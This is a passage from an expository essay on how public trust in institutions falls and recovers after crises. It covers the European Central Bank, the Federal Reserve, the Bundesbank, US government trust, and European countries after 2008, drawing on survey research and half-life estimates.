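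If Spaniards trusted the ECB less because they were losing their jobs, the bank had not used up their trust by making decisions, so the loss is unrelated to n, the number of unpopular decisions in the reservoir equation. The effects of job losses and ECB decisions are hard to separate, because the ECB took many unusual measures in the same years and there is some evidence that unconventional monetary policy tends to lower trust. But people whose own bank had received a bailout in the financial crisis reported more trust in the ECB, so emergency action may have won over some of those it helped.

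National conditions can't be the whole explanation either. In spring 2026, 90% of people in Finland said the country's employment situation was bad, but 79% trusted the ECB (Eurobarometer).

### How long the recovery took

The reservoir model requires a baseline, and the middle of the first decade's range, 25 points, is a reasonable choice. Suppose also that net trust reached its low of −20 in spring 2014. The loss was then 45 points. By autumn 2023, nine and a half years later, the ECB had regained 21 of them, or 47%. By spring 2026 it had regained 36, or 80%. It therefore passed the halfway mark for good at some point between those two surveys, 10 to 11 years after the low. (It may have passed it briefly in 2021, before the dip.)

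A half-life can also be worked out from the two ends of a recovery. If a gap shrinks from one size to another over t years, then

half-life = t × ln 2 / ln(first gap / last gap)

| Assumed baseline | Half-life, measured to autumn 2023 | Half-life, measured to spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 8.8 years | 3.6 years |
| 25 | 10.5 years | 5.2 years |
| 30 | 12.1 years | 6.5 years |

These figures are rough because the date of the low is approximate and the euro area has gained members since 1999, but the gap between the two columns is too large to come from rounding. If support refilled at a constant rate, the half-life would be the same whenever researchers measured it.

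The columns differ because the recovery came in two spurts. Dreher reports that trust in late 2023 was back at its pre-pandemic level, so the ECB must have regained about 21 points by 2019, at nearly 4 points a year. It then made no lasting progress for four years. From autumn 2023 to spring 2026 it gained another 15 points, or about 6 a year. The faster second spurt is a problem for the reservoir model, in which recovery slows as support approaches the baseline.

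The learning model can explain the second rise in trust, because the fall in inflation gave people fresh evidence that the bank could do its job. But trust in the ECB may have risen only because people felt better about the European Union as a whole. Trust in the European Parliament, which does not set interest rates, also rose by 3 points between autumn 2025 and spring 2026, and at 54% it was almost the same as trust in the ECB.

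### Did the inflation surge reduce trust?

From 2021 to 2023, prices rose much faster than central banks had intended. Ehrmann writes of a "rapid, substantial and persistent erosion of trust" in central banks, while Dreher concludes that trust in the ECB held up relatively well. They disagree less than this suggests, because Ehrmann is writing about central banks in general and notes that the surge in inflation had little visible effect on the Eurobarometer's figures for trust in the ECB.

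His clearest example of a collapse is the Bank of England. Net satisfaction with it was 40 to 50 points in the early 2000s, dropped to single digits, recovered to between 20 and 30, and then fell to −20 by the third quarter of 2023. However, British respondents rate how satisfied they are with the way the bank sets interest rates to control inflation, so their answers, like job approval of a court, reflect almost entirely specific support. The British and European figures measure different attitudes in different countries, so they can't show whether the British lost more of their loyalty than people in the euro area did.

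The evidence about the ECB alone is more useful. Both authors discuss the Consumer Expectations Survey, which measures trust from 0 to 10, but they describe the same figures differently. Average trust rose a little between April 2020 and mid-2021, then fell by the same amount, to just above 5 in December 2023. This is a loss if measured from mid-2021, when inflation began to climb, but no change if measured from the start of the survey. The peak may have been unusual, since it followed large emergency programmes by the ECB and governments.

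Average trust can also stay steady while a group of opponents grows. Dreher shows that the share of people with no trust at all in the ECB rose from about 9% in 2020 to 12% in December 2023. Nearly 80% of those who gave a score of 0 in one month did so again the next.

A Dutch survey found a much clearer loss. Trust fell substantially in both the ECB and the Netherlands' own central bank. The difference may be partly due to the survey's ten-point scale, which can record a person's trust falling from 8 to 6, while the Eurobarometer only registers a change when someone stops trusting the bank altogether. Most of the Dutch respondents thought that keeping prices stable was the government's responsibility, which may have spared the central banks some of the blame.

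The loss of trust was persistent in the years after 2008, but the ECB's loss during the inflation surge was not. Net trust was above zero again by autumn 2023 and 15 points higher by spring 2026. Justine Guillochon and Saskia ter Ellen found that inflation affects trust in the ECB only once it is high enough to worry people (Ehrmann), which may be one reason the harm was limited. If so, falling inflation should remove much of the problem.

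### The Federal Reserve

Evidence about the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, is harder to interpret because a long-running Gallup question is about its chair. Eickmeier and Petersen plot the share of Americans with a great deal or a fair amount of confidence in the chair. That share has been higher than the share who trust the government, but it has fallen below its level in the early 2000s. The chair is one of the authorities in Easton's terms, so a new chair can change the answers even if nobody's opinion of the Federal Reserve has changed.

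Ehrmann cites research by Kuang, Weber and Xie, who found that American consumers trust the Federal Reserve more if they think it shares their politics. The national average could therefore stay steady while supporters of the two parties swap levels of trust, as with the Supreme Court after the abortion ruling.

Two other lines of research assume that trust in the Federal Reserve can change without an interest rate decision. Aikman, Monti and Zhang measured trust using Twitter posts that mentioned the bank's competence, ethics or governance. When their measure dropped unexpectedly, consumers became gloomier, and both expected and actual inflation rose. Donald Trump's tweets about the bank during his first presidency affected asset prices and even consumers' long-term inflation expectations. Research on the ECB assumes that low trust encourages political attacks, but attacks may also lower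 trust, which could explain some of the link that Ehrmann and Fratzscher found.

### Do central banks have diffuse support?

All these surveys ask about trust or satisfaction, so they don't show whether anyone is loyal to a central bank as Ruth is loyal to her court. People's trust in the ECB is at least fairly stable, as we would expect if it were deeper than a reaction to the news. From one month to the next, about a third of those in the Consumer Expectations Survey give the same score and another third change it by one point. Differences between people are twice as large as the changes in each person's answers over time (Dreher).

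Stated trust in the ECB may not reflect an attitude to the ECB itself, however. In the same survey, it correlated at more than 0.72 with trust in every other institution, including the United Nations. In the Eurobarometer, the share of people who gave identical answers about the European Union, the Commission, the Parliament and the ECB rose from 28% in 1999–2004 to 58% in 2016–2023 (Ehrmann). The order of the questions may have encouraged some people to repeat their answers, but it can't easily explain the increase.

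Eickmeier and Petersen examined trust in the ECB with a survey of more than 4,000 German households. People whose trust in political institutions was one standard deviation higher rated their trust in the ECB 1.2 points higher on a scale from 0 to 10. The corresponding difference was 0.4 points for the importance people attached to stable prices when deciding whether to trust the bank, and only 0.14 for trust in other people. This last figure nearly quadrupled when Eickmeier and Petersen left trust in political institutions out of the analysis, which suggests that trusting people tend to trust institutions in general, including the ECB. Angino, Ferrara and Secola (2022), in *The cultural origins of institutional trust*, likewise found less trust in the ECB in regions where people trust one another less.

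The ECB therefore seems to share its reservoir of public support with other institutions. It can lose support because of a scandal in Brussels or a recession in Spain, and good monetary policy alone may not restore that support.

In *Instinctive and reflective trust in the European Central Bank*, Angino and Secola tested whether thinking about the ECB changes how much people trust it. Some respondents were asked about their trust early in a survey, so they gave an instinctive answer. Others were asked later, after they had had a chance to learn and think about what the ECB does. Ehrmann reports that trust was 60% in the first group and 57% in the second. The difference came mainly from women who said they understood little of the bank's work.

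So a small part of the ECB's support is a polite first answer, and the rest survives a few minutes' reflection. But trust that survives reflection can still be specific support, as when someone thinks carefully and concludes that the ECB has controlled inflation well. To measure diffuse support, or loyalty, researchers would need questions like Gibson's, for example whether governments should be able to overrule the ECB if it kept interest rates high against most people's wishes.

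The best sign of something like diffuse support is that support for the euro remained stable or even rose slightly while trust in the ECB fell by half. Support for the currency later reached a record 83% in the euro area (Jütting, 2025). People evidently distinguished the monetary order from the bank that runs it, as Easton distinguished a regime from its authorities. The 45-point loss of net trust might have been far more dangerous to the ECB if people had also wanted their old currencies back. But their loyalty to the euro may be practical rather than principled, because leaving a currency union would be costly even for people who never liked it.

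### The Bundesbank

Before the euro, Germany's central bank, the Bundesbank, ran the country's monetary policy and often quarrelled with the government. Several historians and economists whom Ehrmann cites argue that it gained public trust by refusing to give way, and that this trust then helped to keep it independent. In May 1974, shortly before he became chancellor, Helmut Schmidt warned his party's leaders in a confidential report that they could not benefit from a public conflict with the Bundesbank because public opinion would not be on their side. The press obtained the report the day after he took office.

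This is the purest example of the exercise model, although the learning model explains it in almost the same way. When a central bank defies a chancellor, people get strong evidence that it would resist inflation under pressure, which they could not get if it did whatever the government wanted.

However, Schmidt's warning suggests that the Bundesbank's decisions were unpopular with the government but not with the public, which by his own account took the bank's side. A court can gain support in the same way by ruling against a disliked president, but neither case tests whether people accept decisions they themselves hate. The warning also shows that the Bundesbank was already well supported in 1974, so its support may have caused the conflicts as much as it resulted from them.

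Studies of more recent episodes give some evidence about the order of events. Goldberg and Klein found that the ECB, which began with no record of its own, gained credibility through its early decisions, particularly after it first raised interest rates. In the United States, investors revised their view of how the Federal Reserve responds to inflation once it began to raise rates after the pandemic. In both cases the central bank gained credibility by raising rates, which hurts borrowers. But these studies are about credibility, mostly among investors, who can believe that a bank will raise rates without having any opinion about its right to do so.

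## Trust in governments and political systems after crises

Since 1958, surveys have asked Americans how often they can trust "the government in Washington" to do what is right. Someone who answers "only some of the time" may be thinking of the president, Congress or the whole constitutional system. In 1974 the political scientists Arthur Miller and Jack Citrin argued in print over what such answers meant. Anyone who says that a government lost its legitimacy because of a crisis still has to settle what they mean.

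### Miller, Citrin and the meaning of distrust

In *Rejoinder to "Comment" by Jack Citrin* (1974), Miller reports that the share of Americans who did not trust the government at least most of the time rose from 22% in 1958 to 45% by the autumn of 1972. Time magazine reported that the share with high confidence in the federal government fell from 62% in 1964 to 37% in 1970.

Miller (1974), in *Political Issues and Trust in Government*, linked the fall in trust to racial integration and the Vietnam War. People with centrist views on such issues were more likely to trust the government. Those to their left and right were dissatisfied with both parties. Miller called them "cynics of the left", who wanted social change, and "cynics of the right", who wanted more social control. Voters who are unhappy with both parties, unlike those unhappy with only one, cannot hope that the next election will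 help.

Miller cites the sociologist William Gamson on how distrust can spread. People first blame the authorities for a decision they dislike. If their successors also disappoint, people begin to blame the institutions, then the political philosophy that justifies those institutions, and in the end they may want to leave the political community. Distrust thus spreads through Easton's objects of support, from the authorities to the regime to the community.

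Citrin accepted that political discontent had made people more cynical, but he doubted that discontent had risen so far. He thought that many cynical answers were a ritual or expressed dislike of the people in office. In *Comment* (1974), he compared the government to a company with a poor credit rating, and asked whether "one good season" or new managers would restore the rating, or whether the company needed drastic restructuring. If new managers were enough, Americans had withdrawn only specific support, and the reservoir was intact. Miller's view implied that they had also withdrawn some diffuse support, which a new president would not restore.

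Miller and Citrin disagreed even about a single table, which compared people's trust with their answers on whether the form of government should change. Miller complained that Citrin had picked out a few cells and ignored the strong overall correlation. Invented figures show how both could have had a point. If 40% of distrustful people and 10% of trusting people wanted to change the form of government, most of the distrustful would be content with the system, as Citrin's argument requires, but they would still be four times as likely as the trusting to want it changed. As distrust rose from 22% to 45%, the share of all Americans who wanted change would rise from about 17% to 24%. On these figures, about three in ten of the newly distrustful would have turned against the system as well as the government.

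Other figures from the exchange count against the idea that distrust was mainly dislike of the president. Trust correlated at only 0.31 with how warmly people felt towards Richard Nixon, and at 0.32 with how they rated his performance, so opinions of Nixon explained about a tenth of the variation. (Congress was in the hands of the other party, though, and a Democrat could distrust Nixon and still trust the government in Washington.)

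Black Americans who thought the civil rights movement was moving at about the right pace also lost trust in the government. Their net trust fell 73 points between 1964 and 1970, from 54 to −20. Among those who thought it was moving too slowly, net trust fell 103 points, from 58 to −45. Impatience over civil rights can therefore account for only about 30 of those 103 points. The rest may have come from other grievances, such as the war, or from a wider loss of faith in the government.

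A third explanation is the economy. The Monkey Cage's *More on Trust in Government and Mark Lilla* (2010), a post on a political science blog, notes that between 1964 and 1974 growth was slower in each successive election year, except 1972. It cites Luke Keele's analysis of 1970 to 2000, which put the separate effect of Watergate at only about 2 points. If trust mostly follows growth, it measures specific support and should recover when growth does. But Keele's data begin in 1970, after much of the fall in trust.

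In *The Skeptical American*, Cook and Gronke (2004) think that low trust expresses scepticism, an unwillingness to give the authorities the benefit of the doubt, and that most analysts are too quick to call it alienation. The usual confidence question cannot separate the two attitudes because its lowest answer is "very little", which gives respondents no way to say that they expect the government to mistreat them.

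Evidence since 1974 only partly supports each man's view. Americans' trust in government fell until the 1980s under presidents of both parties, fluctuated for decades, and reached record lows after 2016. New leaders evidently did not restore it for long. But the United States kept its constitution through half a century of low trust, which would be surprising if most distrustful people had stopped believing in the political system.

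### Which institutions lost trust

Researchers have since pooled 3,377 surveys conducted in 143 countries between 1958 and 2019, with 5.3 million respondents. They counted every answer as trust or no trust and estimated the underlying trend, accounting for differences in question wording. The table gives their results for democracies from 1990 to 2019, in percentage points.

| Institution | Average change a year | Change over 29 years |
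|---|---|---|
| Parliament | −0.29 | −8.4 |
| Government | −0.25 | −7.3 |
| Civil service | +0.18 | +5.2 |
| Police | +0.43 | +12.5 |

Trust in parliament also falls under a different statistical method, but by twice as much, from 52.5% to 34.5%. Trust in the legal system had no clear trend. Trust therefore fell in representative institutions, which people elect, while trust in the institutions that implement decisions held steady or rose.

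National trust in parliament and national trust in the police move almost independently over time. When trust in parliament changes within a country, trust in the government and in political parties nearly always changes with it (the correlations are at least 0.81), but the correlations between these three and trust in the police are only between 0.11 and 0.17. If people were losing faith in the state as a whole, trust in the police should have fallen along with trust in parliament. This is compatible with the evidence that the European Central Bank shares its reservoir with other institutions, because that evidence compares people with one another. A person who trusts the police more than his neighbours do will probably trust parliament more too.

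Trust in parliament fell in about 36 democracies and rose in six (Denmark, Ecuador, New Zealand, Norway, Sweden and Switzerland), while most countries had ups and downs without a clear trend. The regional and global estimates are so uncertain that the ranges of possible values at the start and end of a period often overlap.

Rising trust in civil servants may not extend to unelected experts who make political decisions. A civil servant who pays out pensions can leave the blame for the pension law to the politicians who passed it. If an official decided for himself whether to close factories, he would be doing the politicians' job, and people might come to judge him as they judge politicians.

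### Greece, Spain and Iceland after 2008

The financial crisis of 2008 and the euro crisis that followed caused one of the largest shocks to political trust since surveys began. *The recession generation* (2024) examines the six European countries that suffered most: Greece, Iceland, Ireland, Italy, Portugal and Spain. Trust in parliament fell more sharply there than almost anywhere else in Europe. The table compares three of these countries with Ireland, which had a similar shock but recovered better. The first two columns cover the whole record up to 2019, and the third extends to 2021 or 2022.

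| Country | Trust in parliament | Trust in the police | People who came of age in the crisis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greece | Lower, after a sharp drop around 2008 | No clear trend | Least trusting after the crisis, and still less trusting than most other ages in 2022 |
| Spain | Lower, after a sharp drop around 2008 | Higher | The same as in Greece |
| Iceland | Lower, after a sharp drop around 2008 | Higher | Less trusting of politicians than older and younger people |
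| Ireland | Sharp drop, but no lasting trend | No clear trend | Least trusting after the crisis, then a partial recovery |

Eleven years after the crash, trust in parliament was still lower than before in Greece, Spain and Iceland. The decline is most striking in Iceland, where people had been among the most trusting in Europe (Vilhelmsdóttir, 2020, *Political trust in Iceland*). Almost the country's entire banking system collapsed in 2008. Yet Icelanders and Spaniards came to trust the police more over the same period, so the crisis did not turn them against every public institution.

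Severe crises seem to damage trust in a way that mild ones do not. *The Effect of the Great Recession on Interpersonal and Political Trust* (2019) uses surveys from 15 European countries between 2002 and 2016 and finds that small changes in national income hardly affect trust, while major recessions reduce it. This pattern resembles the threshold model, with economic failures rather than unpopular rulings as the cause. The paper also concludes that talk of a general "crisis of trust" is exaggerated.

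Gamson's account suggests why trust might recover slowly even after growth returns. Governments that needed rescue loans had to accept spending cuts as a condition, which left them little freedom to do what voters wanted. Voters who voted out one government over the cuts and then saw the next one make more had reason to blame the institutions. If the crisis had discredited only the politicians in office when it struck, their departure should have restored much of the lost trust.

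### Whether support for democracy fell too

Most research finds that support for democratic principles has stayed high in recent decades, and may have risen, while trust in parliaments and governments has declined. Satisfaction with the way democracy works, which lies between the two, fell in some countries after 2008, especially in the short term, but shows no general downward trend. These findings are evidence against the idea that support for democracy usually falls when trust does. They cover many countries together, so they don't rule out a loss of democratic commitment in Greece or Spain.

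The link also looks weak among individuals. In the German panel that Menzner and Schweizer analysed, an unusual drop of one standard deviation in a person's satisfaction with democracy predicted later drops of only 0.021 in rejection of dictatorship and 0.037 in rejection of rule by experts. Dissatisfied people thus became very slightly more willing to let experts govern.

Distrust may instead change which kind of democracy people want. Menzner and Schweizer cite a panel study by Ouattara and van der Meer in which low and declining trust made people less supportive of representative democracy but more supportive of direct democracy, in which citizens vote on policies themselves. People who shift in this way have moved one step up Gamson's ladder by withdrawing support from parliament as an institution, but they still believe that the people should rule.

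The European Union shows a similar order of resilience. In *Mass Public Support for the European Union*, Ringlerova found that individuals' support for the EU was highly stable through the 2008 crisis. Her experiment showed that support for the EU's political community was the most diffuse, followed by support for its institutions and then for the people in office. Easton would have expected this order in a nation state, but it is more surprising in a union that many citizens became part of as adults. Ringlerova also found that growing up inside the EU made no difference to diffuse support in later life, which counts against Easton's emphasis on childhood.

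### How far individuals move, and whether they return

Only panel surveys can show whether the people who lost trust are the ones who later regained it. Six panels from Britain, Germany, the Netherlands, Switzerland and the United States cover between 4 and 32 years. Most people's answers barely changed. In Switzerland, 58% of respondents moved by no more than one point on a 0–10 scale over 19 years. In Britain, 73% moved by no more than one step over about six years that included the Brexit referendum and three general elections.

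On a scale from 0 to 1, Dutch respondents' trust in politicians differed from their first answer by an average of 0.11 after 13 months and 0.15 after 145 months. If each person's trust had changed at random from year to year, the average difference would have grown with the square root of time. Since 145 months is about 11 times as long as 13 months, the difference would have been about 3.3 times as large, or 0.37. The much smaller difference observed suggests that people tend to return to a certain level of trust. That level is close to the baseline in the reservoir equation, although some of the movement must come from people answering surveys inconsistently.

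Changes in people's own lives have little effect on their trust. Britons who lost their jobs became about 5% less trusting, and those who gained a degree became less than 2% more trusting. Political events have a larger but temporary effect. When Dutch voters' preferred party left the government after an election, their trust fell by about one point on an 11-point scale, while the trust of voters whose party had entered the government rose by somewhat less. The gap between the two groups lasted about a year, then closed and reversed for a time.

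Recovery within a year is encouraging, but it followed an election loss, which is a routine disappointment. None of the six panels comes from Greece, Spain or Iceland, so they cannot show how individuals' trust changes after a national collapse. The only panel that covers the American decline interviewed people in 1965, when they were about 18, and again 17 and 32 years later. Their trust changed far more between the first two interviews than trust did in the other panels. Their youth explains part of this, since young Swiss respondents also changed more than older ones, but Vietnam and Watergate may have contributed too.

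If most adults' trust keeps returning to its usual level, it is odd that national trust can fall so far. *The recession generation* considers one possible explanation, that young people who form a lasting distrust in hard times gradually replace their more trusting elders. This is hard to test statistically because a person's age is the year of the survey minus the year of birth. If 25-year-olds in 2013 are unusually distrustful, the reason could be their youth, the bad year or their generation, and researchers have to make assumptions to separate the three. Under such assumptions, the results were inconclusive, with people born between 1983 and 1993 showing the expected lasting loss of trust in only three of ten combinations of country and data source.

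Generational change is too slow to explain a sudden drop in confidence. By a rough estimate, a tenth of the American electorate turned over between 1964 and 1970. Even if everyone who left had been confident in the government and no newcomer was, confidence would have fallen by only about 10 points. It fell by 25, so many adults must have changed their minds. Miller rejected the generational explanation for another reason: in 1970, Americans under 30 were less cynical than those over 60.

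A yes-or-no measure of trust can also show a steep national decline when many people's views have changed only slightly. In a hypothetical country, a fifth of people give each of the scores 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7 out of 10, and pollsters count a score of 5 or more as trust, so 60% of people count as trusting. If a crisis lowers everyone's score by one point, that share falls to 40%.

### People who do not come back

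A recovered average can hide groups whose trust is still below its old level, just as steady national approval of the Supreme Court hid a partisan split in 2022. Jansen (2023), in *When Trust Becomes a Luxury*, found this pattern in the countries that the euro crisis hit hardest. The recession had a greater effect on the trust of disadvantaged people. Average trust later appeared to rebound, but people with low incomes and little education still trusted the European Parliament less than they had before the crisis. Trust in national parliaments may have followed a different course.

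Political disputes can divide a country in the same way. In Britain, overall trust seemed to be recovering after the Brexit referendum, but it had risen considerably among people who voted to leave the EU and fallen among those who voted to remain.

Low trust encourages people to vote for anti-establishment parties or not to vote at all, so it matters politically who stays distrustful and for how long. *Stable or variable distrust* (2026) uses 15 waves of the Dutch panel, from 2008 to 2023, to separate people's usual level of trust from its ups and downs. If poor people who lost trust mostly stop voting, politicians may not notice that these people never regained it.

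### Whether earlier trust protected anyone

The reservoir theory implies that trust built up in good times should limit the damage in bad ones. Iceland offers little support for this, since its trusting public reacted about as sharply as the publics of southern Europe. But trust has further to fall where it starts higher. A drop from 60% to 30% is larger in percentage points than one from 20% to 10%, although each halves trust. We can't tell whether Icelanders' earlier trust limited the damage without knowing how they would have reacted to the same crash if they had been less trusting beforehand.

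Menzner and Schweizer's German panel allows a comparison between people who lived through the same events. Earlier satisfaction with the government and the chancellor slightly protected trust in parliament under Angela Merkel, but not under Olaf Scholz, when satisfaction was falling and protection would have been most useful. People who had long thought well of the economy seemed better protected when they changed their minds about it, but mainly in the Scholz years. Earlier satisfaction did not protect people's rejection of dictatorship. Because the protective effects differed between the two chancellorships, they are hard to separate from the circumstances of each period.

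The larger claim is that a reservoir of trust enables the regime itself to survive. Evidence from the six European countries cannot be used to test this, because all six remained democracies, including Greece, where trust in parliament had fallen steeply. These cases show that a democracy can survive a severe loss of trust in its representative institutions, but continued support for democracy, the benefits of EU membership or the lack of an attractive alternative could have been the reason.

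Comparisons among more countries have trouble separating the effect of trust from that of government performance. Denmark, Norway, Sweden and Switzerland have rising trust in parliament, but they are also rich and well run. If a crisis does them less harm than it does Greece, their money and competent officials could explain both the difference and the trust people had beforehand. Persson and Tabellini's finding that long-established democracies are less likely to collapse has the same weakness, since such countries have had longer to build good institutions as well as loyalty. A convincing test would compare countries that were equally well governed and suffered equally severe shocks but started with different levels of trust.

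High reported trust doesn't always mean that a government is secure. In Eastern Europe and Central Asia, trust in parliament rose only in countries that were not democracies: Belarus, Kazakhstan, Russia and Uzbekistan. Some of their citizens may have meant what they said, but others had good reason to be careful with interviewers.

Elections may provide some of the protection that the theory attributes to the reservoir. Dutch voters recover from an election defeat within about a year, perhaps because they can look forward to the next one, and a public that is furious about a crisis can remove the government and keep the constitution. This works only if the new government can act differently, which was difficult for countries under rescue programmes. Unelected experts are in an even weaker position, because if voters cannot replace them, people who dislike their decisions can blame only the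 institution.

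## How fast lost support returns, and what speeds it

Dutch voters recover from an election defeat within about a year, while Americans' trust in their government has not returned to its 1958 level. The table compares these cases with other losses of support by courts, central banks and governments. Its figures for national governments in the euro area come from *Public Support for the Euro and Trust in the ECB* (Jonung and Roth, 2020), which measured how far net trust fell between 2008 and 2013 and how much had returned by November 2018.

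| Attitude | Size of the fall | Half regained | All regained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in politicians, Dutch voters whose party left office | About 1 point on an 11-point scale | Within about a year | Within about a year |
| Net trust in national governments, euro area | 25 points | Within 5 years | Within 5 years |
| The same, Portugal | 49 points | Within 5 years | Within 5 years |
| The same, Ireland | 46 points | Within 5 years | Within 5 years |
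| The same, Greece | 50 points | Not by November 2018 | Not by November 2018 |
| The same, Spain | 103 points | Not by November 2018 | Not by November 2018 |
| Trust in parliament, Iceland | Steep | Unclear | Not by 2019 |
| Net trust in the European Central Bank (ECB), euro area | About 45 points | 10 to 11 years | Not by spring 2026 |
| Loyalty to the US Supreme Court after *Dobbs* | About 12 points | Not by October 2023 | Not by October 2023 |
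| Trust in the US judicial branch | Roughly 13 points by 2022 | Not by September 2026 | Not by September 2026 |
| Trust in the US government | 23 points, 1958–72 | Not lastingly | Not in the five decades since |

Changes in net trust exaggerate how many people changed their minds. If one person in ten switches from trusting to distrusting, net trust falls by 20 points, so Spain's fall is equivalent to about half the public switching.

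The size of a loss does not determine how fast support returns. The Portuguese and Greek governments lost almost the same amount of net trust, but over the next five years Portugal's regained 68 points and Greece's 11. An institution can also recover fully and still be less trusted than one that has not. By late 2019 national governments had returned to their earlier, low level of net trust, while the ECB was still well short of its earlier, high level. Even so, net trust was −2 for the ECB and 23 points lower for national governments, according to *Citizens’ attitudes towards the ECB, the euro and Economic and Monetary Union* (Bergbauer, Hernborg and colleagues, 2020).

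### How uncertain a half-life is

The share of people who gave no loyal answer to Gibson's three statements about the Supreme Court rose from about 30% before *Dobbs* to about 42% after it. If a survey repeating the statements in July 2025, three years after the ruling, had found 36%, the court would have regained half of its lost support, which means the loss would have a half-life of three years.

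However, each survey included about 1,000 people, so the difference between two surveys has a margin of error of about 4.3 points. The court may have regained anywhere from 1.7 to 10.3 of the 12 points it lost, so the half-life could be as short as 1 year or as long as 14, even if we treat the original loss as exact.

A change of polling company adds to the uncertainty. If the new company recruited a sample 3 points more hostile to the court, the true figure would be 33% and the half-life 1.5 years. The comparison with October 2023 has this problem, but the one between July 2020 and February 2023 does not, because NORC ran both surveys (Gibson).

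The baseline matters just as much. If 33% of people, rather than 30%, normally did not give a loyal answer, the court lost only 9 points and had regained 6 of them, so the half-life is 1.9 years.

The main difficulty in measuring the ECB's recovery is choosing a baseline. Jonung and Roth count from 2008, when trust was near the top of its usual range, and find a loss of 50 points instead of 45. On their count, the ECB had regained 72% of its loss by spring 2026 instead of 80%. Sampling error is a minor concern because the Eurobarometer of spring 2026 interviewed 26,415 people across the European Union, enough to measure net trust to within a point or two.

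### Whether trust is easier to destroy than to create

Slovic (1993), in *Perceived risk, trust, and democracy*, argued that trust is fragile because it takes a long time to build and one mishap can destroy it. This is known as the asymmetry principle. One reason he gave is that bad events, such as accidents and lies, are more specific and easier to notice than good ones. For example, it is hard to say how many successes a nuclear power station achieves by running safely for a day.

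Slovic and his colleagues gave people 45 statements about the management of a nuclear plant and asked how much each would raise or lower their trust. In *A Psychological Approach to Understanding how Trust is Built and Lost*, Eiser and White (2006) report a re-analysis of the answers on a scale from −7 to +7. On average, bad news lowered trust by 4.73 points and good news raised it by 3.07. In *Trust, the Asymmetry Principle, and the Role of Prior Beliefs*, Poortinga and Pidgeon (2004) surveyed 396 people in Britain about genetically modified food and also found that bad news had the larger effect.

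Many people already disliked both technologies, so bad news may have counted for more because it confirmed what they thought. To test this, White and Eiser described six good events and six bad ones, attributing them either to the nuclear industry or to the pharmaceutical industry, which the public viewed less negatively. Bad news affected trust in the nuclear industry more than good news did, but the reverse was true for the pharmaceutical industry. White and other colleagues found a similar contrast between food colourings and vitamins. The two surveys in *New Information and Social Trust* (2002) also found that both the kind of news and people's existing trust mattered.

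Even a disaster may change opinions less than the asymmetry principle suggests. Eiser and two colleagues happened to survey people about nuclear power shortly before the Chernobyl accident, and questioned the same people again afterwards. Opposition had grown only modestly, and people's earlier attitudes still strongly predicted their later ones.

These results imply that an institution with many supporters is better protected than Slovic's argument suggests, but that it has difficulty recovering once it loses them. Someone who trusts a court tends to dismiss a story about a biased judge as an exception. If enough such stories turn him against the court, he will start to dismiss the fair rulings instead. Support would then return more slowly than it fell, even if people paid no more attention to bad news than to good news.

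Repeated interviews about the ECB partly support this idea. Dreher found that people's monthly increases and decreases in trust were about equally common and equally large, which counts against a general asymmetry. People with no trust were the exception: 79% of them gave the same answer the next month, a higher share than among people with complete trust. If everyone with no trust had the same monthly chance of leaving that group, half would have left within three months and only 6% would have stayed for a year. The group did not shrink, so either new people kept replacing those who left or a core of committed opponents never left.

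### Replacing officeholders

If voters blame only the people in office, trust should return soon after an election removes them. Ireland, Portugal and Spain offer a rough test, because voters in all three threw out their governments in 2011. Two years later, net trust in the national government was still far below its 2008 level in each country. It then recovered completely in Ireland and Portugal, but Spain regained only 26 of the 103 points it had lost. Greek voters replaced their leaders in 2012 and again in 2015, but trust there barely recovered.

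A change of government was therefore not enough to restore trust. It may still have been necessary, since nobody knows how much trust would have returned under the old ministers. But new ministers who take office in a severe economic crisis, unlike those who follow a routine election defeat, inherit the problem that made people angry.

Life tenure makes this kind of reset much harder for the US Supreme Court. If each of the nine justices serves for 27 years, one of the six conservative seats falls vacant every four and a half years on average. Democrats would need to fill two of those seats to gain a majority, which would take about nine years of uninterrupted control over appointments. It could take longer if conservative justices waited for a Republican president before retiring.

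However, satisfaction can change faster than the court's membership. Republican approval of the court rose by more than 40 points between 2015 and 2017, even though the only justice to join in that time, Neil Gorsuch, replaced another conservative. Republicans may have been responding to having a president of their own party, who would choose new justices.

After Mario Draghi replaced Jean-Claude Trichet as president of the ECB in November 2011, trust in the bank kept falling until spring 2014. A new president was evidently not enough to restore it. ECB presidents serve a single eight-year term, and the public has no direct way to demand a different policy. Rehm and Ulrich (2025) note in *The End Justifies the Means?* that only a change to the European treaties or a ruling by one of the highest courts could sanction the bank.

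Trust in the European Commission and the European Parliament fell less than trust in the ECB and recovered faster. Both had positive net trust from 2017, while the ECB was still slightly negative in autumn 2019 (Bergbauer and colleagues). Europeans elected a new Parliament in 2014 and a new Commission took office later that year, so the contrast is consistent with new members resetting trust. But the media had presented the ECB as one of the main bodies responsible for handling the crisis, so it may have attracted more of the blame.

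Shorter terms might speed recovery, but they would also give officials more reason to avoid unpopular decisions. Long terms exist largely to prevent this. They protect a central banker who raises interest rates, but they also keep him in office after the public has lost confidence in him.

### Better performance

An institution can regain trust without replacing its leaders by producing better results. Jonung and Roth estimated how net trust changed with unemployment in the 19 euro countries, separately for the crisis and the recovery.

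| Change in net trust | For each point by which unemployment rose, 2008–13 | For each point by which it fell, 2013–18 |
|---|---|---|
| European Central Bank | −5.3 | +2.2 |
| National governments | −3.5 | +4.1 |

If unemployment rose by 4 points and then fell by 4, net trust in the ECB would end up about 12 points below where it started, while net trust in national governments would recover fully, ending about 2 points higher. This fits the idea that elections help restore trust, because a new government can take credit for a recovery without having been responsible for the slump. But other things changed between the two periods, including the ECB's policies, so the difference may have another cause.

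From 2010 the ECB bought government bonds on a huge scale, and critics accused it of financing indebted states and exceeding its powers. Rehm and Ulrich combined 50 Eurobarometer surveys from 1999 to 2023 to test whether these policies reduced trust in the bank. They conclude that trust was determined by each country's economic performance and not by the disputed policies. Trust even rose during the pandemic, when the ECB again bought bonds on a large scale.

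Their result suggests that people will forgive controversial methods if the economy does well, but a simpler explanation is that most people paid little attention to bond purchases. An emergency measure that everyone notices, such as closing businesses, might harm trust even if it worked.

Economic recovery does not always fully restore trust. Eurofound's *Trust in Europe bounces back with economic recovery* calls the loss of trust after 2008 largely temporary, but adds that trust in national institutions had not returned to its earlier level in several of the worst-hit countries.

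Good performance may also take years to raise trust. When White and Eiser ranked Slovic's 26 pieces of good news by their effect on trust, a year without problems at the plant came near the bottom and five years without problems came in the middle. Recovery is harder still for a court because people disagree about what good performance is, and a liberal ruling that regains a Democrat's support may lose a Republican's.

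### Apology, inquiry and sanction

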